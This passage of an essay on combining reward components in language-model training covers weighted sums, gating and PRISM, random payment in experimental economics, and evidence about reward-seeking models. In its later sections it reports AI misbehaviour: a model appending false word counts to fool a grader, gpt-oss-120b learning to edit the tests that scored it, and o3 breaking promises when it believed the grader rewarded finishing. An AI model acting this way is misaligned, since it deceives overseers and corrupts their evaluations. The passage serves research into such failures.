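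Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, relative to the primary weight, before training settles on the auxiliary action. They assumed that no response can satisfy both scores.

| ρ | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, starting mostly on the primary action | GRPO, starting mostly on the auxiliary action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
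| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

On easy prompts, GRPO has a wider safe range than plain policy gradient. On hard prompts, the range shrinks, depends on the initial policy, and can disappear. Real training sets contain both kinds of prompt, and what the model learns on the hard ones can carry over to the easy ones.

The experiments mostly support this view. When Li and colleagues gave negative answers between 10% and 50% of the weight, every version of the 1.7B model eventually gave almost only negative answers, though this took longer at smaller weights. The 4B model did not collapse at a weight of 10%, and its pass@4 was 0.616. A 10% weight on brevity failed at both sizes. So a weight that is safe for one model and score may not be safe for another.

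There may be a further problem that the model leaves out because it treats ρ as fixed, whereas training is supposed to raise it. Qwen3-1.7B solved 7% of the problems per attempt at the start and 31% after training for correctness alone. Under the sum, Qwen could learn to stop trying while it was still bad at the task, and never reach the point where trying earns more reward than not trying.

Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr.GRPO does, wasn't enough by itself. With equal weights, it left the two Qwen models at 0.174 and 0.212 on the brevity task. Li and colleagues didn't combine it with a small weight, where it is most likely to work according to their model.

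### Gating

Gating changes which combinations earn credit. With a primary score R_P and an auxiliary score R_A, Li and colleagues use

$$R_{\text{gate}} = R_P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}.$$

At λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is long or short, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short one earns 1. The paper's second theorem reverses the first, showing that in the same two-score model, GRPO with this reward converges on the primary action from any starting policy, for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1. A response that satisfies only the auxiliary score has the lowest reward in its group, so its advantage is never positive.

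On the mathematics problems, gating kept most of the benefit of training for correctness and shortened responses by 33% for the smaller model and 44% for the larger. The smaller model's accuracy per attempt stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, so gating, unlike the weighted sum, doesn't depend on precise tuning. With the negative-answer score, gated models matched those trained for correctness alone.

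Gating stops a response from earning anything for brevity alone, but a policy can still trade accuracy for brevity. At λ = 1, a short method that is right half the time earns 0.5 on average, while a long method that is right 90% of the time earns 0.45. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that aiming for the auxiliary score never improves the chance of satisfying both, but in practice it can. Single-attempt accuracy for Qwen3-4B was 50.3% after training for correctness and 43.8% after training with gating. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 76.6% and 62.7%.

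The method also needs a primary score. Li and colleagues propose to find it by training the model briefly on each score alone and choosing the score that moves the model least. They measure movement by how improbable the retrained model's responses are under the original model. They reason that the original model almost never takes a shortcut such as giving the same negative number every time. In all their tests the procedure chose correctness, and the auxiliary scores moved the models 2.8 to 23 times as far. But the procedure measures how ordinary the rewarded behaviour is rather than how important it is. A score for politeness would barely move a model that is already polite, and might well be chosen.

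### Constraints and minimums

Constrained training sets a target for one component and maximises another. Li and colleagues tested a constraint that required half of all responses to be short. The software raised the weight on brevity while the policy was below the target and lowered it once the policy was above. The weight then fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone, but the Qwen models stayed collapsed. A policy that writes only bare answers probably no longer produces the longer solutions that training could reward. The method worked better on the Llama models, whose accuracy stayed above 60%.

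The constraint also protected the less important component. The experiment doesn't test setting a minimum level of correctness and maximising brevity, which would be closer to what most designers want.

Rewarding the lower of the two scores seems to rule out substitution completely, because a wrong short answer earns nothing, but it failed for a different reason. In the two-score model, both actions satisfy both scores with probability η, so this reward does not favor aiming for correctness. In the mathematics experiment, a correct solution of 300 tokens earned 0, while a bare guess earned 1 about an eighth of the time, so guessing earned more on average. With negative answers, the 1.7B model could earn a reward only on the 5% of problems where the right answer was negative, and it stalled at a pass@4 of 0.387. The 4B model collapsed. The minimum is right for a designer who has no use for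 a response that fails on either score, but here a long correct solution was still useful.

Penalising movement away from the original model didn't solve the problem either, because a weak penalty allowed the collapse and a strong one prevented the model from learning anything. Normalising the scores separately before adding them, or randomly leaving out the brevity score, also led to collapses on the brevity task.

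### One policy for each component

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the rewards apart during training and combine the resulting policies when the model writes. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns what failure looks like on any of them. All of these share one network, and a short learned prefix tells the network which policy to follow. At each step of a response, the software adds up the policies' scores for every possible next token:

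$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}.$$

Here z_k⁺ comes from the positive policy for component k, z⁻ comes from the negative policy, and the weights satisfy Σα_k − γ = 1. A user can change the weights after training.

The positive policies resemble those of an agent that sees the result of the draw before it acts, but PRISM then blends them. In the derivation, the blended policy is the one that would maximise

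$$\sum_k \alpha_k R_k - \gamma\,\psi,$$

with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The term ψ is large whenever any one reward is low. Without the negative policy, this is an ordinary weighted sum. On the blood-test menu with weights of a half, A and B are worth 0.5 and C is worth 0.4. Now suppose that ψ is one minus the lower score, and that both positive weights and γ are 1. A and B are then worth 0, and C is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. It's the penalty for failing on any component that stops one score from making up for another, and separate training alone would not.

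Liang and colleagues tested PRISM on two sets of science questions, ScienceQA and the harder GPQA, with one reward for correctness and one for following a format. When DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, was trained on the sum of the two rewards, its answers were both correct and properly formatted on 54.0% of ScienceQA questions and 6.3% of GPQA questions. PRISM raised these figures to 68.5% and 28.4%. Most of the gain came from better formatting, since accuracy rose by only two points on ScienceQA and under four on GPQA. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gains on the combined measure were about one point or less. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report an advantage of 8.0 points over the best alternative on an overall average, but recomputing that average from their component figures gives about 2.6.

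These tests are also easier than the brevity experiment. Format and correctness are nearly separable, so η is close to 1 and adding the rewards loses little. PRISM's memory and computation also grow with the number of policies, so two rewards require about three times as much of each, both in training and in use.

### Rewarding each part of an output for its own component

If an output has several parts, each part can have its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After giving its main answer, the model is asked for a second output, called a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. The main answer's reward still combines correctness, style, safety and other qualities, while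 the confession's reward depends only on honesty. Neither reward affects the other output.

A model trained to confess can cheat, keep the reward for cheating, and earn another reward for admitting it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions even when the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of fooling the grader. But it's easy to show how the trick worked, so an honest account may convince the grader more often than that, in which case honesty earns more reward on average.

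To test this, OpenAI trained the model against a deliberately weak grader. One prompt required a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of the wrong length and put "(12)" or "(18)" after them, which fooled the grader. In its confession, the model admitted the counts were wrong. As training went on, the grader became worse at judging the main answers, while the model came to confess nearly 100% of its failures. Across a wider set of tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without admitting it in 4.4% of cases on average.

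The arrangement is close to what the economists' theorem requires, because the model can change the confession without changing the reward for the main answer. Damani and colleagues did something similar by applying the confidence score only to the words that state the confidence. This approach doesn't help with brevity and correctness, which depend on the same words. OpenAI also says that confessions report bad behaviour without preventing it, and don't solve the problem of balancing several qualities in the main answer. Barak and colleagues found that training made confessions more complete on most of their tests, but apparently less so on one for deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted to wrong answers without admitting why it gave them.

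### Whether one number is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising a single reward could account for intelligence in general, and that this reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues disagree, and recall Sutton telling them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They point out that some policies cannot be found with any choice of weights, and that an agent trained on one total must learn again when people's priorities change, while one that has learned the components separately could adapt at once. They concede that their approach usually takes more computation.

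Defenders of a single reward can reply that it need not be a sum. Gating gives each response one number, and so does rewarding only its lower score. The *Multi-Reward Hacking* experiments are therefore evidence against adding components, but not against using a single reward. This holds for longer tasks too. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn any function of an episode's rewards into an ordinary sum. The new reward at each step is the change in the function's value since the previous step. If the goal is to maximise the lowest reward and the original rewards are 3, 5 and 1, the new rewards are 3, 0 and −2, which add up to 1. The agent must also see the relevant information about earlier rewards, in this case the lowest so far.

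Nägele and colleagues tried this on Lunar Lander by penalizing the spacecraft's highest speed. They consistently got better trade-offs between speed and the original reward than with a penalty added at every step. Their method also partly answers an objection from Vamplew and colleagues, who expected a non-linear reward to arrive only at the end of an episode, which would slow learning.

A single reward can't express every goal about averages. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with the goal of maximising one score while keeping the average of another at or above zero. One plan always scores (1, −1), which breaks the limit. A second plan scores (1, −1) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so it averages (0.5, 0) and is better because it meets the limit. If each plan is replaced by an even chance of following that plan or scoring (0, 1), the first average becomes (0.5, 0) and the second (0.25,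 0.5). Both now meet the limit, and the first is better. Adding the same possibility to both plans has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom. Defenders of single rewards can call such goals incoherent, but limits on average cost or risk are common in engineering, and people who set them may not be willing to give them up to satisfy an axiom.

Defenders also reply that nothing is lost if the weights are right. In the two-score model, the sum goes wrong only when the designer cares more about correctness than the weights imply, and a designer who would never trade one long correct answer for ten short wrong ones shouldn't have used weights that allow it. This is a fair answer for plain policy gradient, although the right weight on brevity may be tiny. It's less convincing for GRPO, because when a group has no correct answer, brevity has the same effect at any positive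 weight.

Gating also has a problem when no component clearly comes first, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For the blood-test menu at λ = 1, their formula with thoroughness as the primary score gives A 0.5, B 0 and C 0.28, so the policy writes a full page. With brevity as the primary score, A and B trade places and the policy writes a single line. C loses both times, even if the designer values each response by its lower score and so prefers C.

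## Whether the agent obeys the independence axiom

The square-root agent in the earlier examples is risk-averse, but it follows expected utility theory, so paying one component at random keeps its separable choices from influencing each other. Many people don't follow that theory, mainly because they violate its independence axiom. Since the 1980s, economists have argued about whether random payment still produces honest answers from people who violate the axiom.

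### The Allais choices

For any gambles X, Y and Z, and any probability p above 0, the axiom requires that

$$X \succsim Y \iff pX + (1-p)Z \;\succsim\; pY + (1-p)Z,$$

where pX + (1 − p)Z means playing X with probability p and Z otherwise. Z is the same on both sides, so it should not affect the choice.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that test the independence axiom. One way to present them is with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn.

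| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | €1m | €1m | €1m |
| First choice, risky | €1m | €5m | 0 |
| Second choice, safe | 0 | €1m | €1m |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | €5m | 0 |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance at five million in the second. Within each choice, the first 89 tickets pay the same under both options, and the last eleven tickets are identical across the two choices. By the axiom, anyone who takes the safer option in one choice should therefore take it in the other. The first preference implies that 0.11u(1) is greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both.

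Rank-dependent utility, a theory that drops the axiom, does fit them. It lists the prizes from best to worst, x₁ to x_n, and passes the chance of getting at least each prize through a weighting function w:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u(x_i)\,\big[w(p_1 + \dots + p_i) - w(p_1 + \dots + p_{i-1})\big].$$

If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that w(p) = p², and that nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In the first choice, the sure million is then worth 1 and the risky option 0.990. In the second, the safer option is worth 0.012 and the riskier one 0.020. Lowering a probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight by about 0.02, while lowering it from 11% to 10% reduces its weight by only about a tenth as much.

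### How a draw can distort an answer

Charles Holt pointed out in 1986 that random payment puts every subject in the position the axiom describes. Suppose a subject has settled all but one of n choices, and still has to choose between X and Y. The whole experiment now offers either

$$\tfrac{1}{n}X + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)C \quad\text{or}\quad \tfrac{1}{n}Y + \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)C,$$

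where C is an even draw among the choices already made. A subject who obeys the axiom ranks these two as they rank X and Y. A subject who violates it may not, and then the answer depends on C.

*Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, by Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, gives the example of an agent with u(x) = √x and w(p) = p^0.9. The agent chooses twice between a sure $30 and an even chance of $100, and one of the two choices is randomly selected for payment.

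| Choices | Overall gamble | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| $30 both times | $30 for certain | 5.48 |
| One of each | $100 (25%), $30 (50%) or nothing (25%) | 5.53 |
| The gamble both times | $100 (50%) or nothing (50%) | 5.36 |

The agent takes the $30 when it faces the choice once. With random payment, it takes the $30 in one task and gambles in the other, even though the tasks are identical and only one will pay. Its weighting function inflates small chances proportionally more than large ones, so the gamble becomes more attractive when the random draw reduces its chance of paying. Multiplying the prizes by K, as the lottery rule does, would not change these choices, because it would multiply all three utilities by the same number.

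The distortion can also make subjects choose more cautiously. In a version of Holt's example that Healy presents, the subject chooses between a sure $1 and an even chance of $3, and also between a sure $2 and the same gamble. The subject prefers $2 to the gamble and the gamble to $1. Honest answers leave a one-in-four chance of ending up with nothing, while taking the sure amount both times guarantees at least $1. Some rank-dependent subjects will therefore take the $1 to avoid that risk, even though they prefer the gamble.

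Edi Karni and Zvi Safra applied similar reasoning in 1987 to the puzzle of preference reversal. *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?* describes the puzzle this way: many people choose a safe gamble over a risky one but put a higher money value on the risky one. Experimenters usually elicit these values with a random draw. The subject states a value m, the experimenter draws an amount d at random, and the subject gets the gamble if d is below m and d dollars otherwise. Karni and Safra wrote out this procedure as a two-stage gamble and found rank-dependent preferences for which the best strategy is to report a lower value for the preferred gamble. They proved that reversals are impossible in every experiment of this kind only if subjects follow expected utility theory. So the apparent inconsistency might come from the payment scheme. Later experiments contradicted this explanation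 of actual reversals, but the theorem remains valid, and Healy traces the old belief that random payment requires expected utility to that theorem.

### Reducing two stages to one

Both arguments turn a two-stage gamble into a one-stage gamble by multiplying the probabilities. If a task has a 50% chance of counting, and the agent has a 50% chance of winning $100 when it counts, they treat the task as a 25% chance of $100. Economists call this reduction of compound lotteries. The arithmetic is correct, but an agent need not value gambles that way. Healy notes that Karni and Safra relied on reduction without saying so.

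Suppose the agent from the table doesn't use reduction, but instead replaces each task's gamble with the sure amount it finds equally good, and only then considers the draw. It values the even chance of $100 at about $28.70. If it chooses $30 in both tasks, it gets $30 whichever task is drawn. If it gambles in one, it gets something worth only about $28.70 to it when that task is drawn. So it answers honestly, choosing $30 both times, though it has the same weighting function as before and still violates independence when it ranks one-stage gambles.

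This is the reply that Azrieli, Chambers and Healy make to Holt and to Karni and Safra. Their theorem needs statewise monotonicity, which compares what two payments give in each state, meaning each result of the draw, and places no restriction on how an agent ranks the gambles that the draw can select. Brown and Healy, in *Separated Decisions*, show in two steps what happens when reduction is added. Write ⟨X, Z⟩ for a draw that pays X with probability p and Z otherwise. Then

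$$X \succsim Y \;\Rightarrow\; \langle X, Z\rangle \succsim^{*} \langle Y, Z\rangle \;\Rightarrow\; pX + (1-p)Z \succsim pY + (1-p)Z.$$

The first arrow is monotonicity and the second is reduction, and together they imply the independence axiom. An agent that violates independence must violate at least one of them. Random payment can still work if the agent violates reduction, but it is no longer guaranteed to work if the agent satisfies reduction.

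So it matters how many people reduce. Healy summarises a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy in which people valued bets on urns, some with known contents and some whose contents were drawn at random. Only 17% treated the two-stage urns as equivalent to the matching one-stage urn, and nearly all of them were also indifferent to unknown odds. Just 1% both reduced and cared about unknown odds, the combination that would cause trouble. But Halevy paid for all four valuations, which could have distorted them. *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout, 2012) found no violations of reduction among people who made only one choice and were paid for it, so people may reduce more readily than Halevy's figures suggest.

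### An agent that is honest only under the sum

For some agents, adding up rewards works even better than paying one at random. In 1987 Menahem Yaari proposed a "dual" theory, in which an agent's preferences are linear in money and non-linear in probability, the reverse of expected utility. Cox and colleagues show that such an agent answers honestly when the experimenter pays for every choice, provided that one random event determines the outcomes of all the choices and their good outcomes occur together.

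For example, suppose an agent has u(x) = x and w(p) = √p, which makes it an optimist. In each of two tasks, it can take a sure 0.72 or a bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. The same coin flip settles both bets. The agent values a single bet at √0.5, or about 0.71, so it would take the sure amount if it faced either task alone. Suppose also that the lottery rule doubles the reward it draws and that the agent reduces compound lotteries.

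| Choices | Value under the sum | Value under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two sure rewards | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| One of each | 1.43 | 1.53 |
| Two bets | 1.41 | 1.41 |

When the reward components are added up, this agent takes the sure reward both times, as it would if it faced each choice alone. When one component is paid at random, it mixes its choices. The usual argument for paying one at random assumes that agents value reward nonlinearly and weight probabilities linearly. If an agent instead values reward linearly and weights probabilities nonlinearly, paying one at random causes the distortion it was supposed to prevent.

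### Whether people merge their choices

None of this matters if people isolate their decisions. Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Does the Random-Lottery Incentive System Elicit True Preferences?*, were the first to test whether they do. All subjects saw the same problems, but some knew in advance which problem they would be paid for, while others were paid for one chosen at random. Wakker (2007), in *Message to referees who want to embark on yet another discussion*, reads the result as showing that subjects isolate, and complains that more than half of economics referees still reopen the matter. Brown and Healy consider the results mixed, because random payment passed in one comparison and failed in the other.

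In *On the Validity of the Random Lottery Incentive System*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) ran three experiments comparing random payment with designs in which each person faced a single real task. They found no significant difference and attributed the gaps they observed to sampling variation.

Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt (2014), in *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice Problems, the Isolation Hypothesis and Random Incentive Mechanisms*, got a different result with 581 subjects at the University of Kiel. Everyone chose between a sure €4 and a 50% chance of €10. Some made only that choice. Others also made a second choice, and a coin flip decided which of the two would pay. In a repeat of the experiment, every sure amount was €1 higher. The table gives the share who took the 50% chance of €10, with two figures where the researchers tried both orders of the two choices.

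| Second choice | Original | Sure amounts €1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 31.1% |
| €3 or an even chance of €12 | 51.9%, 59.3% | 29.0%, 33.9% |
| €5 or an even chance of €8 | 80.6%, 78.6% | 52.6%, 43.1% |

Four of the eight comparisons with the single-choice group were significant. Where the second choice had an effect, people seemed to balance the two. Most took the generous gamble for €12, and many of them then took the sure amount in the other choice. In the repeat, most took the generous sure amount, and more of them then gambled in the other choice. The agent that mixed $30 with an even chance of $100 behaved the same way. But a decoy effect would also produce this pattern, because €4 looks better beside €3 and worse beside €5. Healy raised this problem with designs in which groups see different menus.

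In *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, Cox and colleagues compared seven ways of paying 466 people in Atlanta for the same five choices. One choice was between a sure $6 and an 80% chance of $10.

| Payment | Took the sure $6 | Estimated chance of a risky choice, all five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One choice only | 15.5% | 0.72 |
| One at random, pairs shown in turn | 45.0% | 0.56 |
| One at random, all pairs shown first | 50.0% | 0.62 |
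| Every choice, each paid before the next | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Every choice, separate draws at the end | 52.6% | 0.57 |
| Every choice, one shared draw at the end | 52.6% | 0.65 |
| The same, divided by five | 35.0% | 0.67 |

Random payment matched the behavior of people who made only one choice no better than most rules that pay for every choice, and it made people more cautious. The evidence about the independence axiom also changed with the payment rule. Five of the seven rules produced data that conflict with expected utility theory, but the people who made only one choice showed no significant violation.

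Here too, the people with a single choice never saw the other pairs. But a decoy can't be the whole explanation, because the 40 people who saw the pairs in turn were already more cautious in the first round, before they had seen any other pair (p = 0.003). The group that saw everything first, however, did not differ significantly in its own first round. Brown and Healy add that the same researchers found no significant difference when they compared random payment with a group that faced all the choices but knew which one would pay.

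Brown and Healy's own experiments follow that stricter design. Subjects made twenty choices between a safe gamble, which paid $10 or $5 with equal chances, and a risky one, which paid $15 or nothing. The chance of $15 rose from 5% in the first row to 100% in the last. Some subjects knew that only row 14 would pay, and for the rest a die picked the row. In one experiment all twenty rows appeared together in a list, and in the other each appeared on its own screen, in random order. The table shows how many subjects chose the risky gamble in row 14, where the chance of $15 was 70%.

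| Display | Random row pays | Only row 14 pays |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate screens | 59.0% | 55.6% |

Random payment changed behaviour when the choices were shown in a list (p = 0.041) but not when they were on separate screens (p = 0.697). Brown and Healy suggest that a list encourages people to treat the rows as one large decision and so reduce it to a single lottery, while separate screens discourage this. Their explanation also fits the earlier studies, since the one failure among the stricter tests, in Starmer and Sugden, came from choices shown in a list. But it is still a conjecture, and the samples were small, with about sixty people per group. A direct test of whether the effect of random payment differs between the two formats gives a p-value of about 0.08.

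A third group saw row 14 by itself, and 55.7% took the risk. If Brown and Healy had compared only this group with the random-payment list, as several earlier studies did, they would have found almost no difference and concluded that random payment worked. The list seems to have made people bolder while the draw made them more cautious, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### When the draw hedges against unknown odds

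So far the agents have known their odds. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that many people also dislike not knowing them. Baillon and colleagues use a version with two bags of two chips each. The known bag has one red chip and one blue, and the unknown bag may have any mix of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the known bag whether the winning colour is red or blue. No probabilities can justify this preference, since red and blue can't both have less than an even chance in the unknown bag.

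This preference, called ambiguity aversion, also conflicts with independence. The axiom implies that someone who finds the red and blue bets on the unknown bag equally good should find a coin flip between them no better than either. But an ambiguity-averse person prefers the coin flip, because it turns unknown odds into known ones.

| Bet that pays | Unknown bag gives red | Unknown bag gives blue |
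|---|---|---|
| Red | win | lose |
| Blue | lose | win |

Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which of two colours to bet on has an even chance of winning, whichever chip is drawn. Howard Raiffa used this in 1961 to argue that ambiguity aversion is unreasonable, since anyone who dislikes betting on a bag with an unknown mix of colours can choose a colour this way. When a subject bets once on each colour and the experimenter pays for one of the bets at random, the subject gets the same even chance without tossing a coin.

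To see whether people use this hedge, Baillon and colleagues offered 434 volunteers €10 for a correct bet on the known bag or €10.20 on the unknown one. Some volunteers picked a colour and chose one bag. Half of them gave up the extra 20 cents to bet on the known bag. The others chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die decided which choice paid. Only 28.7% of them picked the known bag both times when the die roll came first, and 25.3% when it came last. It seems that about half of the ambiguity-averse people merged their two choices, and the other half treated each one in isolation.

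Volunteers who answered by flipping a coin would also have produced 50% in the first group and 25% in the others, but they would have given the four possible pairs of answers about equally often. Instead, the most common pair was the unknown bag both times, chosen by 72 of 174 volunteers. Two further groups answered six questions each, which allowed a finer classification. Most of those who didn't show strict aversion were neutral or mildly averse, as one would expect if the draw hides a dislike of ambiguity but doesn't turn it into a liking.

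The order of the die roll and the chip draw made no significant difference, which is a problem for the pay-one theorem. If the die has already selected the red bet, a monotonic agent that prefers the known bag for red should choose that bag, and likewise for blue. The volunteers who merged the choices instead behaved as if the order of the two random events were irrelevant, which is incompatible with monotonicity for an ambiguity-averse person. Baillon and colleagues conclude that almost nobody in their sample both merged the choices and satisfied monotonicity.

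In a follow-up with 215 people, the experimenters sometimes filled the unknown bag only after the draw had selected a bet. Some theorists hold that randomising cannot protect against a bag filled afterwards, because its contents could still be the worst possible for the selected bet. Strict aversion was still 11 points lower with the draw than without it, but the pandemic cut recruitment short and the evidence is weak (p = 0.093). On these figures, only about a quarter of ambiguity-averse people used the draw as a hedge.

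Paying for both bets would reveal even less. If someone bets on red and on blue from the same bag, exactly one bet wins, so placing both bets on the unknown bag would earn a certain €10.20, and nobody would have a reason to avoid that bag. The same could happen with reward components. Suppose an agent answers two prompts for a grader who prefers either formal or informal writing, and the agent doesn't know which. If it writes one answer formally and the other informally, it has an even chance of success under the lottery rule and is certain of one success under the sum. Neither rule shows how the agent would deal with an unfamiliar grader if it could give only one answer.

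### Whether a rational agent would obey

An agent that violates independence might be making a mistake that a more capable agent would avoid. The main argument that violating independence is a mistake is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off than if it had not traded.

The second Allais choice can be split into two stages. In the first, the agent has an 89% chance of ending with nothing. Otherwise it reaches the second stage, where it gets either a sure million or a 10-in-11 chance of five million, depending on its plan. Suppose the agent prefers the plan with the gamble beforehand, but would prefer the sure million on reaching the second stage. It starts with the plan for the million and pays a trader a small fee to swap to the gamble. If it reaches the second stage, it pays another fee to swap back. It therefore gets what its original plan would have given it,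 minus one fee if it never reaches the second stage and two if it does.

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent obeys independence if it carries out its plans and chooses at each point by looking only at what can still happen. Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005), in *Are bygones bygones?*, call the second condition separability, meaning that behaviour doesn't depend on history or on events that can no longer happen. They note that it is standard in decision theory but open to question.

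Edward McClennen questioned the money-pump argument for independence in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "resolute" agent selects the best overall plan and sticks to it, so it buys the gamble, refuses to swap back, and can't be pumped. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that such an agent must act against its own preferences at the moment of choice. It keeps the gamble while preferring the million, because of a plan designed partly around an 89% chance that is now gone. If it no longer prefers the million, its preferences depend on something that can no longer happen, and that dependence needs a justification.

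A "sophisticated" agent predicts that it would swap back, so it declines the first trade. This protects it from the trader, but not from every loss. Suppose it starts with the gamble and a free option to switch to the million later. It knows it will switch later, but it now prefers to keep the gamble, so it will pay someone to remove the option. This is also a money pump on the usual definition, because the agent could have kept the gamble for free by not using the option.

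Random payment has the structure of this two-stage gamble, because the draw picks one answer to count and makes the others irrelevant. An agent that follows Hammond's two principles answers each question as if it were the only one. A resolute agent plans its answers for the whole experiment, so they can differ from those it would give to each question alone, and it would not want to change them after seeing the draw. Subjects can't revise their answers once the draw is known, so a sophisticated agent's answers, like a resolute agent's, depend on how it values the combined gamble.

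Lara Buchak goes further in *Risk and Rationality* and defends a form of rank-dependent utility as a standard for rational choice. In her risk-weighted theory, a person may reasonably care about the overall shape of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is, as well as its average. The weighting function represents how much they care, and the Allais choices can be rational. If Buchak is right, a fully rational agent could reduce compound gambles correctly and still give the mixed answers that Cox and colleagues describe, so greater intelligence would not make random payment more reliable.

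Other opponents of the axiom appeal to ergodicity economics, a programme led by the physicist Ole Peters. An agent in this theory maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, so it bets differently when gains compound than when they add up, and its preferences seem to change with context. Critics reply that its bets change because its opportunities do. They argue that when gains compound, the agent is maximising the expected logarithm of its final wealth, which is an ordinary utility function and obeys independence. Under the lottery rule, such an agent would behave much like the square-root agent, answering honestly when choices are separable and compromising when they are coupled.

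Defenders of the axiom can also redescribe the outcomes. Ending up with nothing after turning down a sure million feels worse than ending up with nothing when that was likely all along. If these count as different prizes, the Allais choices no longer violate independence. Critics usually object that no behaviour could then violate it. A sharper test is to give the money to a charity and never tell the chooser the result, so that disappointment can't affect the choice.

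The independence axiom can be preserved by redescribing each prize to include what else the draw might have given, but this weakens the case for random payment. The proof for paying one component at random assumes that a lie about one menu leaves the prizes from the other menus unchanged. Under the new description, changing one answer changes the value of every other prize, so the truthful answers may no longer be the best.

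## Whether a trained model has an attitude to risk in reward

The dispute over the independence axiom concerns agents that already rank gambles over payoffs. A trained policy may have no preference for reward, in which case neither adding up the reward components nor using one at random can give it a motive to hedge.

### High reward without a wish for reward

Turner argues that reward builds habits and need not become a goal. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of reinforcement learning, describes a simple extreme case, in which a model memorises a look-up table of good actions for every training environment. That model would score perfectly without representing reward.

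If the table's entry for the blood-test prompt were response C, an economist could fit a curved utility function to it. But the model would give the same response if told that a different grader would now score its work, because the table has no entry for graders. An agent that wants reward would change its behaviour, so this test can measure reward-seeking.

### Evidence that some models seek reward

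Højmark and colleagues built their method on that difference. One application was the o3 experiment described earlier, in which a late version broke a promise far more often if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Most of their tests used programming style choices that have no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks.

Their first attempts failed in an instructive way. They taught a model that one authority preferred a certain style, and the model often inferred that other authorities preferred it too. A model that adopts the grader's style might then be trying to please users. The researchers therefore set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned from invented documents that the grader preferred style f and users preferred the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is how often each copy uses f, the measure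 is

$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader prefers } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{users prefer } f),$$

where logit R is ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. On this scale the gap in promise-breaking was about 0.7 for the early version of o3 and 4.2 for the late one.

For the style tests, the researchers took four versions of o3 from the same training run and fine-tuned each one 36 times, once for each combination of three style choices, six pairings of authorities and two directions of disagreement. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three authorities grew during training. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become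 more responsive to whatever the documents described. The growth was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but mixed on longer agentic tasks.

Training that rewards cheating had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on coding problems until it learned to edit the tests that scored it. On one style choice, the original model shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating one by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts in the same comparison were 2 and 15 points.

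The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor choice of documents. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that every model trained this way seeks reward.

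### Which models come to seek reward

*Physics of RL* offers an account of why the results might differ. It sorts responses into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and tracks how common and how successful each kind is. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of the first kind. If p is its share and m₁ and m₀ are the average rewards of the two kinds, plain policy gradient changes the log-odds at a rate proportional to

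$$p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0).$$

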